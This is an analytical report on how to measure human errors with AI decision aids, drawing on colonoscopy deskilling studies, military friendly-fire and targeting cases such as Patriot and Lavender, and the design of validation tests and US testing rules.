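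*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

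| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the aid arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the aid off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the aid on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points on unaided days has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

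But the design can't establish that the endoscopists lost skill. Nobody knows how many patients had adenomas, so a lower detection rate could mean more misses or fewer adenomas to find. The mix of patients probably changed, because Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier endoscopists may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths.

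The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in fewer patients with the aid than they had found without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. A change in the patients would lower detection both with and without the aid, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for, and the figures can't separate the two. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced the aid would have helped. If detection there had fallen by four points over the same months, only two points of the decline would have been left to attribute to the aid.

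Even if the aid did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have lost motivation rather than ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A reminder may be enough for endoscopists who have stopped looking hard, but those who can no longer recognise a flat growth need retraining.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had an AI aid, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with the aid and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced endoscopists, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients,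 neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced group, the 95% interval still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. That group also found no more with the aid than without it, so its members may never have relied on it. The inexperienced group had well over a year of extra practice by the end, which could hide a loss of skill. The Norwegians had also stopped using the aid, while the Poles were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using the aid. If so, an air-defence crew would perform worst just after its software suddenly failed during a battle, and a test some weeks after removing the aid would miss the problem.

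### Why combat records are weaker

MASAI's researchers could count misses because they followed up the women whom radiologists had cleared. Armed forces seldom have similar follow-up for the targets their analysts pass over. When an analyst rejects a suggested launcher, usually nobody can go and check whether it was there. A unit mostly examines the places it has struck, and even then it may have only drone images of the rubble.

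Suppose that an aid and its crew search 1,000 sites, of which 100 hold a launcher.

| | Launcher | No launcher | Does anyone check afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid suggests a target and the crew strikes it | 60 | 10 | Yes |
| Aid suggests a target and the crew rejects it | 10 | 40 | No |
| Aid suggests nothing | 30 | 850 | No |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | |

The unit checks its 70 strikes and finds that 60 hit a launcher, a success rate of 86%, and ten were errors. It also missed 40 launchers, because the crew rejected ten of them and the aid never suggested the other 30. Those misses are not in the record, which contains only ten of the 50 errors.

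The record can also improve while the unit makes more errors. If the crew becomes stricter and strikes only 40 sites, 39 of them with launchers, its success rate rises to 97.5%, but it misses 61 launchers and total errors rise from 50 to 62. The unit also can't learn from this record whether the crew is too sceptical of the aid, because that depends on the sites the crew rejected.

An organisation can misjudge even the cases it examines if it treats the software's output as the truth. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues recount how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The software was not AI, but for years the Post Office would have recorded each false shortfall as a theft that the software had caught. A targeting cell would have the same problem if it recorded everyone killed in a strike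 as a militant because the aid had listed them as one.

### USS *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Armed forces investigate disasters thoroughly, and an inquiry can establish facts that routine records leave out. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write in their West Point paper that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the plane as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it.

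The US Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending, and one reported a military code, which may have come from another aircraft at the airport. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and blamed the errors on stress and an unconscious distortion of the data. Aegis supplied correct altitude and transponder data, but people had to use them to identify the aircraft. The crew may have misread the display instead of deciding to distrust it. Better training in when to trust software would do little to prevent a misread altitude, but a clearer display might help.

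On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. Other contributing factors it listed included the broad criteria by which the software recognised such missiles, the battery's poor communications with its headquarters and a probable fault in the aircraft's own identification equipment. Acting on a wrong label is a commission error under the broader definition, but it is doubtful whether this case meets Skitka's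 narrower one, because the crew had little means of checking the label in the time available.

Kahn and colleagues, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the two cases to contrast the services. They describe the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. The British finding about training fits their account. But the accidents happened 15 years apart, with different equipment and threats, and a few disasters can't show how either service's crews usually behaved.

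A single incident proves that an error can happen, and a good inquiry can show how, but one incident provides almost no evidence of how often the error happens. If one such error occurs in 10,000 engagements, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400,000 to about one in 1,800. In practice, the number of engagements is often unknown, and people study the incident only because something went wrong.

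The Patriot error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of 11 engagements, or 18%, were wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that the possible encounters between Patriot units and friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. The 18% would matter to someone who had just learned that a Patriot had fired, while a pilot about to take off would care more about the rate per sortie. Neither rate shows whether crews with less automation would have shot down fewer friendly aircraft or could have stopped any missiles.

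Even a long list of accidents can't show whether a decision aid reduces errors overall. The US road-safety agency NHTSA examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, and its initial investigations found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. To determine whether the software made driving safer, the agency would also need the distance driven with and without it on similar roads.

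### What is known about Lavender

Much of the public argument about AI aids in war concerns Lavender, an AI system Israel has used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* and the news site Local Call published accounts by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. They also said that a check of several hundred randomly chosen names had found the system right about 90% of the time.

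The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues cite later press reporting in their West Point paper and conclude that the early claim that decisions were made in seconds was likely incorrect. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

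These accounts imply different kinds of error. If officers approved names in seconds without using evidence that they could have checked, they may have shown automation bias. If a commander decided that a 10% chance of a wrong name was acceptable, even an unbiased officer who followed that rule would produce wrong strikes. A stricter threshold would reduce those errors, but retraining the officer would not.

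The 10% figure comes from anonymous sources who described an internal check to the press, and no one has published the check. With 300 names in the sample, the 95% interval would be roughly 7% to 13%. Even if the figure is accurate, it would apply only to names that the software put forward, not to people whom the military killed or militants whom the software overlooked. The reported check also concerned links to Hamas, not whether a strike was lawful or whether the person was at home when the bomb fell. There is no figure for how often analysts without Lavender chose the wrong person, which may have been more or less than 10% of the time.

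The same officers told *+972* that, to save time, the military dropped its usual assessment after strikes on junior militants the system had marked. If that is true, there may be no good record from which to calculate an error rate.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from Israel's reported use of AI decision aids that these aids have become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets and may leave people little meaningful involvement. Their analysis is legal and relies on the same disputed reports. Shereshevsky notes that armed forces used to leave many lawful targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. An aid that finds such targets quickly could greatly increase destruction without a single mistaken identification, and even a perfect error count would not capture that harm. He adds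 that nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would have destroyed much less without such aids.

### What is known about Maven in combat

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven also come from the press. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven's software, which did far worse in snow. These figures measure soldiers and software separately, so they don't measure how accurate soldiers are when they work with Maven. The software has also probably changed a good deal since then.

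Kahn and colleagues report in their West Point paper that the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time it needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. They also cite reporting that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, and that such aids helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. These findings concern speed and volume. The paper does not count the targets that Maven or the staffs using it got wrong, or those that both overlooked. Because volume rose so much, the number of wrong strikes could have increased even if each decision became more accurate.

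A strike in such a war can hit the wrong building because of an old map, a mistyped coordinate or a human analyst's mistake, yet people may blame Maven simply because the headquarters used it. To find out whether the aid contributed, an inquiry would have to establish what the software displayed at the time, what data it drew on, what the operators did with it and whether they would have chosen the same building without it. Finding only that the target data were out of date would not show whether the aid contributed, since the software may have made old data look current.

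### Monitoring an aid after fielding

Operators may not notice that an aid works badly, because they see one case at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. No single doctor could have worked out the model's error rates from the patients on one ward. Outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

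Random audits can uncover such failures if they cover rejected and unmarked cases as well as accepted ones. In the 1,000-site example, auditors could check all 50 rejected suggestions and a random tenth of the 880 sites where the aid suggested nothing. They would expect to find about three launchers in those 88 sites. That would suggest about 30 among all 880, with a 95% interval from about 6 to about 85. The estimate would be more precise if they sampled more of the sites that the software had almost suggested and gave each of those sites less weight.

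The auditors need to judge each case without knowing what the aid or the crew decided, preferably from evidence that neither had, such as later imagery or a visit after the fighting. They often won't be able to settle a case, and leaving out the unsettled ones can mislead. Suppose they settle 30 of the 50 rejected suggestions and find four launchers. Any number of the other 20 sites could also have held launchers, so the crew wrongly rejected between 4 and 24 suggestions. If the unsettled sites are mostly the camouflaged ones, the true number is probably not close to four.

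Audits are slow, so a unit also needs to know how well its crews catch wrong advice now. Instructors can insert known errors into the aid's advice during training, much as airport security services project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Doing this on a live air-defence console would be reckless, since a crew might fire. Suppose a crew catches 18 of 20 seeded errors in training and reports 45 wrong labels in a month of operations. If it catches real errors at the same 90% rate, the aid made about 50 errors and the crew missed five. But if real errors are harder to spot and the crew catches only 60% of them, the aid made about 75 and the crew missed 30. Instructors therefore need to make the seeded errors as similar as they can to the aid's actual mistakes.

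Regular periods without the aid maintain a crew's own skill and provide a current unaided baseline. These periods should be scheduled at random, or commanders will choose quiet days. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI. For dangerous tasks, the unaided periods can take place in a simulator. They need to be longer than most units would like, because detecting a rise in errors from 12% to 15% takes about 2,000 decisions with the aid and as many without it, and more if a few operators make most of the decisions. The comparison also needs a measurement from before the aid was introduced. In the Polish centres, detection with the aid was about three percentage points higher than on unaided days after its introduction, but about three points lower than in the months before.

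Operators will know about some problems that never reach an audit, such as a near miss in which a crew almost fired on a friendly aircraft but stopped because someone recognised its route. Near-miss reports are an easy way to learn what kinds of mistake occur, provided that nobody punishes the people who file them. They are a poor measure of frequency, because twice as many reports may mean twice as many near misses or just a more approachable commander. If an audit finds 40 near misses in a month when crews reported ten, the unit learns that crews report about a quarter of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* passes on advice that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. Short notes like these would help military investigators too, although a crew with ten seconds to decide could write one only afterwards.

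Finally, an aid's accuracy can drift because the world changes or because the developer changes the software. An enemy may start using decoys, or a new camera may make every picture slightly darker. A change in how often the aid raises an alert can be a warning sign, and it can be detected without ground truth. If software that used to mark 10% of pictures starts marking 20%, either there are more targets or something has gone wrong. The aid can also become less accurate while the rate stays the same, because new false alarms can replace the real targets that the software has stopped finding.

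Before installing an update, a unit can run the old and new versions on the same archived cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did this with mammograms and the software that MASAI used. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. For interval cancers, which screening had not found, the figures were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older one. A military unit whose archive held only confirmed strikes might conclude that an update finds more targets when it had improved only at finding those that crews already found.

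## Validating a demonstration before fielding

Records from daily use are available only after an aid has begun to influence real decisions. The DASH events came before that, but there are no published figures on how often crews made errors while using the tools. An armed force that has seen a promising demonstration therefore still needs a validation test to determine whether typical operators make fewer errors with that aid than without it, and which new errors they make.

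The example here is a weapon-matching aid like those the Air Force tried in July 2025. The aid proposes an aircraft and a weapon for a target, and the operator accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. A final choice counts as an error if the crew could not carry it out, if it would probably fail or if it would break the rules of engagement.

### Before the first trial

The tester first freezes the software version, including the model, its settings, its data feeds and the display. If the developers repair a fault halfway through, the trials before and after the repair test two different products, and the tester has to start again with fresh scenarios.

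The tester then writes down the claim and the pass mark. The claim might be that battle managers choose bad pairings less often with version 4.2 than with their present methods. The aid might pass if the whole 95% interval for the difference shows fewer errors, and if operators choose a weapon that endangers friendly troops in fewer than 1% of decisions. If the aid is expected to deliver an improvement of four percentage points, requiring a measured improvement of four would be a mistake, because chance would push the result below four about half the time. Fixing the pass mark in advance also stops the organisers from judging the aid on speed instead if the accuracy results are disappointing.

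The next step is to list the errors that the aid might add, with a way to seed each one.

| Possible added error | How to seed it | What the operator could check |
|---|---|---|
| An infrared weapon for a target under cloud | Feed the software yesterday's weather | Current weather report |
| An aircraft already assigned to another target | Delay the tasking data by ten minutes | Live tasking list |
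| A blast that would reach friendly troops | Give the software an old troop position | Latest position report |
| The best aircraft missing from the options | Delete it from the software's data | Full list of aircraft |
| A target that has moved out of range | Freeze its position in the software | Radar track |

The missing aircraft could cause an omission error, and the others could cause commission errors. If there is nothing to put in the last column, operators cannot avoid the error. The aid's real failures make better seeds than invented ones. Testers can find the real failures by running the software without operators on thousands of simulated problems.

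The operators in the test need the same rank, training and experience as the people who will use the aid. Volunteers are likely to be keener on new software than the average crew, so it is better to choose operators from a duty roster. The operators should also get the same training on the aid that ordinary units will get, rather than a week with the developers.

People with no connection to the developers write the scenarios and list every acceptable pairing before the test, since a target may have several. Testers keep the scenarios secret even after the test, so that developers cannot tune the software to them, and save some unused scenarios for testing later versions.

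### Four conditions

The tester compares operators with no aid, operators with the normal aid, operators whose aid contains seeded errors, and operators who lose the aid after a period of use. The results below are invented.

| Condition | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 12% |
| Normal aid | 8% |
| Aid with seeded errors (spoiled problems only) | 46% |
| Aid withdrawn after six weeks of use | 15% |

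Operators without the aid keep their usual charts, reference tables and software. Otherwise evaluators could credit the aid with a benefit that a good reference table would have provided. These operators also get as much practice on the task as the others.

In the seeded condition, each operator might get 20 problems, with the aid giving wrong advice on two of them. The tester chooses those two at random for each operator, so the unaided group's 12% error rate can serve as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, the wrong advice raises the error rate by 34 percentage points, to 46%. The tester still needs to score the first problem with wrong advice separately.

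For the withdrawal condition, operators use the aid for six weeks and then lose it without warning, as they might in a cyberattack. Operators from the normal-aid condition can also take part in this one, so the four conditions need only three groups. The unaided group has to spend the same six weeks doing the task without the aid.

These results can also show how bad conditions would have to get before the aid stopped being worthwhile. If the normal aid is wrong on 5% of problems, and operators make errors on 6% of the problems it gets right, their overall error rate is

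0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 46% = 8%

Crews using the aid make errors at the unaided rate of 12% when the aid is wrong on 15% of problems. An enemy whose decoys made the aid wrong three times as often could therefore cancel its benefit, unless the same decoys also fooled crews working without it. Breakdowns matter less on average. With error rates of 8% when the aid works and 15% when it is down, it would have to be down more than 57% of the time before crews did worse than if they had never had it. But an enemy will try to disable the aid when the fighting is hardest, and errors may do the most harm then.

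### Judging answers without knowing their source

Some errors can be identified without a judge, such as assigning an aircraft that doesn't have enough fuel. When experts have to decide whether a pairing would work, they should not know whether the operator had the aid. Kott and colleagues hid the source of their plans by retyping them in two styles. For weapon matching, a clerk can put every answer into the same short form and mix the aided and unaided answers together. At the end, the judges guess whether each answer came from an aided operator. If half the answers are aided and the judges guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

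Two judges should score each answer separately, but a high rate of agreement can mislead. If each judge passes 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. For judges who agree on 90% of answers, it is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The judges achieve less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so the tester should give them clearer criteria before the main test.

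Judges' mistakes also make real differences look smaller. If judges pass 20% of bad answers and fail 5% of good ones, true error rates of 12% and 8% will appear as 14% and 11%. The four-point improvement looks like three, and the tester needs more than twice as many decisions to detect it than if the judges made no mistakes.

The final report has to cover every tool and every run, including those when the software crashed. If a tool works well in 34 runs, badly in two and crashes in four, leaving out the crashes raises its success rate from 85% to 94%. When several companies compete, publishing only the winner's score also leads readers to mistake luck for quality, as with the best of six tools in Las Vegas.

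### How many operators a test needs

A test with no dangerous errors only puts an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate is 1%, a tester has about a 5% chance of seeing no dangerous errors in 300 independent trials, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without one therefore support only a rate below about 1%. The upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a dangerous error.

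It takes more trials to show that an aid reduces errors from 12% to 8%. A common standard is 80% power, which means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880

But decisions by the same operator are not independent, because a skilled operator tends to get most of them right and a poor one does not. If each operator makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *r*, the tester has to multiply the total by

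1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With 20 decisions per operator and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The total rises to about 2,550 decisions per group, or about 128 operators. Giving each operator more problems would reduce the number of operators needed, but less than proportionally.

| Decisions per operator | Operators per group | Decisions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 247 | 1,235 |
| 10 | 168 | 1,680 |
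| 20 | 128 | 2,560 |
| 40 | 108 | 4,320 |
| 100 | 96 | 9,600 |

At this correlation, the group needs at least 88 people, however many decisions each operator makes. The true correlation is unknown before the test, so a small pilot to estimate it is useful. The same clustering also weakens the evidence from a clean safety record. If 15 operators make those 300 trials, the trials provide only as much information as about 103 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3%.

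Three groups of 128 operators, 384 in total, would measure the effect of seeded errors fairly well, since 256 spoiled problems would give the 46% a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The groups would be too small to reliably detect a rise from 12% to 15% after withdrawal, which would require about 295 operators per group.

Most exercises are far smaller. With 12 operators per group and 20 problems each, the test has about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the fall from 12% to 8%. If such a test finds no significant difference, that shows neither that the aid is useless nor that it is harmless.

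### When there are too few operators

A paired design, in which each operator works both with and without the aid, is much more practical because it needs far fewer than 256 operators. If each operator solves 20 problems each way, and general skill affects both scores equally, about 40 operators can detect the fall from 12% to 8%. If only half of the variation in skill carries over, because some people use software better than others, the test needs about 84. The design still needs different problems in the two rounds and a random order.

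Simulation lets testers present more problems and lets crews fail safely, but it doesn't increase the number of operators available for testing. Before relying on a simulator, the tester can recreate several past live exercises in it and check whether crews make the same kinds of errors at similar rates. If live crews often make bad choices because radio messages are garbled, and the simulator's radio is always clear, the simulation will understate their error rate. The Pentagon manual on operational tests, DoDM 5000.101, requires testers to validate simulations, and specifically to examine how faithfully they represent the system's performance and its environment.

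CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) proposes giving testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so that each programme does not have to build its own. This would save time and make results easier to compare. However, a fault in a shared simulator could mislead every programme that used it.

A limited release is another option when a full test is impossible. The aid can first run without crews seeing its output, so testers can compare its advice with what crews decide alone. This exposes many of the software's errors at no risk, but it doesn't show how operators would respond to them. Afterwards, a few units can use the aid for the tasks it has handled well, with a second person checking each decision.

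If eight units are to get the aid, the armed force can introduce it in two units each quarter and draw the order by lot. The units still waiting provide a baseline. Because crews in the same unit share habits, eight units give much weaker evidence than the number of crew members suggests. Seeded errors should still be introduced only in the simulator. The plan should state beforehand what would stop the release, such as a single proposal that endangered friendly troops and got past both checks.

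### What US rules require

Several of these steps are already in DoDM 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024.

| Step | What the manual requires |
|---|---|
| Unseen scenarios | An independent dataset that has no case in common with the developers' data and that testers do not share with them |
| Fixed version | A record of model and data versions, and of when developers train the model |
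| Errors the aid might add | An evaluation of the consequences of potential errors, and test cases that could push the system beyond its limits |
| Operators | A strategy for evaluating the human-machine team |
| Use after fielding | A monitoring plan, timely detection of changes in the data, and criteria that trigger new tests |
| Unaided group, number of operators, blind judges | Nothing specific |

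Under the manual, developers and testers share some test data so that they evaluate the model consistently, and testers withhold a separate, independent set. The withheld data must represent real operations and include both familiar and new kinds of example. The programme manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the datasets. Contracts are also meant to give testers enough access to the developers' data and models to check the developers' results.

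As the last row of the table shows, the manual has a large gap: it does not specifically require an unaided group, so a programme manager short of time could leave one out. A good tester could still include one in the human-machine strategy, and the manual refers to other Pentagon instructions for general test procedures.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. A weapon-matching aid trained on labelled pairings would therefore fall under it, but a language model that did the same job would not. This exclusion has become more important as armed forces have adopted language models. Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the department's manuals, showed no amendment to DoDM 5000.101 in July 2026. (The Department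 of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War.)

Two guidebooks from 2025 give advice on testing during development, before the independent operational test. The February guidebook on AI-enabled systems argues that exhaustive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because small changes in input can alter the output and developers keep changing the software. It recommends that testers join a project early and combine physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a specification. The Department of Defense left the testing of generative AI for later editions.

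The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, dated September 2025, covers continuous testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance. In runtime assurance, a simpler and more predictable component monitors the running system and intervenes if the system breaks a limit. In a weapon-matching aid, a simple rule could block any infrared weapon when the weather report shows cloud over the target. That would prevent one type of error without retraining the model, though it could also block some usable weapons.

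CNAS (2024) describes an unofficial dialogue in which experts from the United States, China and other countries looked for shared principles for testing military systems that use AI. The dialogue could help testers agree on methods, but because it is unofficial, it cannot oblige any government to adopt them.

### A smaller test office and new legislation

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, oversees the armed services' own testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The office previously had 94 employees, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). Hegseth wrote that an internal review had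 found redundant and non-essential work that hindered rapid deployment, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Former officials thought the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Staff told the auditors that they had too many programmes or had to cover fields they did not know. They also thought troops were now more likely to receive systems with undocumented faults. Their views may be biased because their office had just lost half its staff, but a reviewer without expertise in the system is less likely to notice a missing control group.

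Prototypes often reach the field through a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the test office's list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route in February 2026. An aid that did well in a demonstration could therefore reach crews without that office reviewing its tests.

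In December 2025, Congress enacted Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which creates a team under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer to assess AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reports that the department must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and that the team ends by 2030. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for a department-wide framework that covers performance standards and testing procedures. If the framework includes generative AI, it could fill the main gap in DoDM 5000.101. Its value will depend largely on whether it covers how people perform with a model or only how the model performs alone.

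The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act has sections on deploying AI models rapidly and on reporting AI incidents. Congress had not yet agreed on the act in mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

A planned Pentagon testing system called Mystic Depot is more directly relevant to decision aids. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose software for testing new AI models on military tasks. The software is also supposed to assess whether people and machines together achieve better results than either alone. That would require measuring error rates for people alone, machines alone, and the two together, although a request for proposals is far from a working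 test.

### Whether testing delays useful tools

The case for fielding aids sooner is that an untested tool may be better than none and an enemy will not wait. The Department of War (2026) takes this view in its January AI strategy, which states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing among the areas where officials must remove "blockers" and lets a new board waive requirements not set by law. It also calls for deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. One of its projects develops AI agents for battle management and decision support.

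The strategy calls for evidence from continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days, and from measures of usage and effect on the mission. Operators can report a confusing display within days, but they are much less likely to reveal an error they did not notice.

Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned of the opposite danger in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. If the military fields systems too fast for fear of losing to China, he argued, troops will discover in battle that some do not work as intended, while the enemy tries to counter them.

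A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose an aid will be used for up to two years and either reduces or increases the error rate by four percentage points. The armed force can field it now, or test it first and field it only if it helps. The table shows how likely the aid must be to help for fielding it now to prevent more errors than testing it first, assuming the test is always right.

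| If the aid is harmful | Six-month test | Three-month test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices for two years | 80% | 89% |
| The unit notices after three months and stops using it | 33% | 50% |

Fielding an aid before testing it is reasonable if units can quickly recognise when it is harmful. If they can't, a commander has to be very confident in the aid to skip the test, and the shorter the test, the harder it is to justify skipping it. To detect a small rise in errors, units need thousands of decisions with known answers, which combat seldom provides.

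The state of monitoring is not encouraging either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that in a GAO survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The ten are a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge of the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026.

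The GAO noted in December 2025 that problems discovered during tests had contributed to delays in weapon development. Those problems existed before the tests, and finding them earlier would usually have made them cheaper to fix. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the GAO recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and getting continuous feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

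CNAS makes similar proposals. It wants the armed services to place operators with developers early in a programme, and it wants testers, operators and programme offices to keep revising the performance measures together. It also proposes adapting safety rules written for crewed systems, since testing an uncrewed vehicle puts fewer lives at risk. These changes could shorten testing without weakening it, provided the three groups stop revising the measures before the validation test begins. The operators who worked with the developers would also have to not take part in that test, because they would know the aid far better than a typical crew.

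Other parts of the process can take longer than a test. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. The commentary supports removing old barriers but argues that the Pentagon lacks the staff and equipment to evaluate models that change every few months. It adds that a rushed evaluation can defeat its purpose, because operators will avoid a model whose failures nobody has studied. That is plausible, but experiments on automation bias suggest that operators may just as easily trust such a model too much.

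The dispute is also about which rules apply. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. A bill in the U.S. Congress similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that only ranks targets for an officer does not meet that definition, even if the officer approves every target in a few seconds. Critics can therefore argue that rules based on autonomy leave out decision aids that have nearly as much influence on who dies as autonomous weapons do.

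The reply is that a person still decides, and that DoDM 5000.101 covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they are autonomous. This is a good answer for an aid that recognises vehicles in images, but a much weaker one for a planning aid built on a language model, which would fall outside the manual and probably outside the directive too. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". His examples were mine-hunting and missile defence, so an update may not address decision aids.

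### When an update requires a new test

The manual lets each programme manager set the criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. It also requires test plans to identify measures that testers must repeat when the system gains new sensors or data, or when the threat changes. The criteria could reasonably tie the size of the test to what has changed.

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| A menu or colour that does not affect the advice | Confirm that the advice is identical on stored problems |
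| A retrained model with the same task and display | Run the old and new versions on withheld problems, then give operators those on which the advice differs |
| A new kind of error, ranking or explanation | Repeat the normal and seeded-error conditions with operators |
| A new task, region, sensor or type of user | Repeat all four conditions |

An updated decision aid may need a new test with operators even if its accuracy score has not changed. If the old and new versions each get 940 of 1,000 problems right but share only 20 of their 60 failures, the update has corrected 40 errors and introduced 40 others. A crew that learned to distrust the old version in cloud may trust the new one in mountains, where it has become worse. The crew's overall error rate with the aid could rise for some weeks until they learn where the new version fails.

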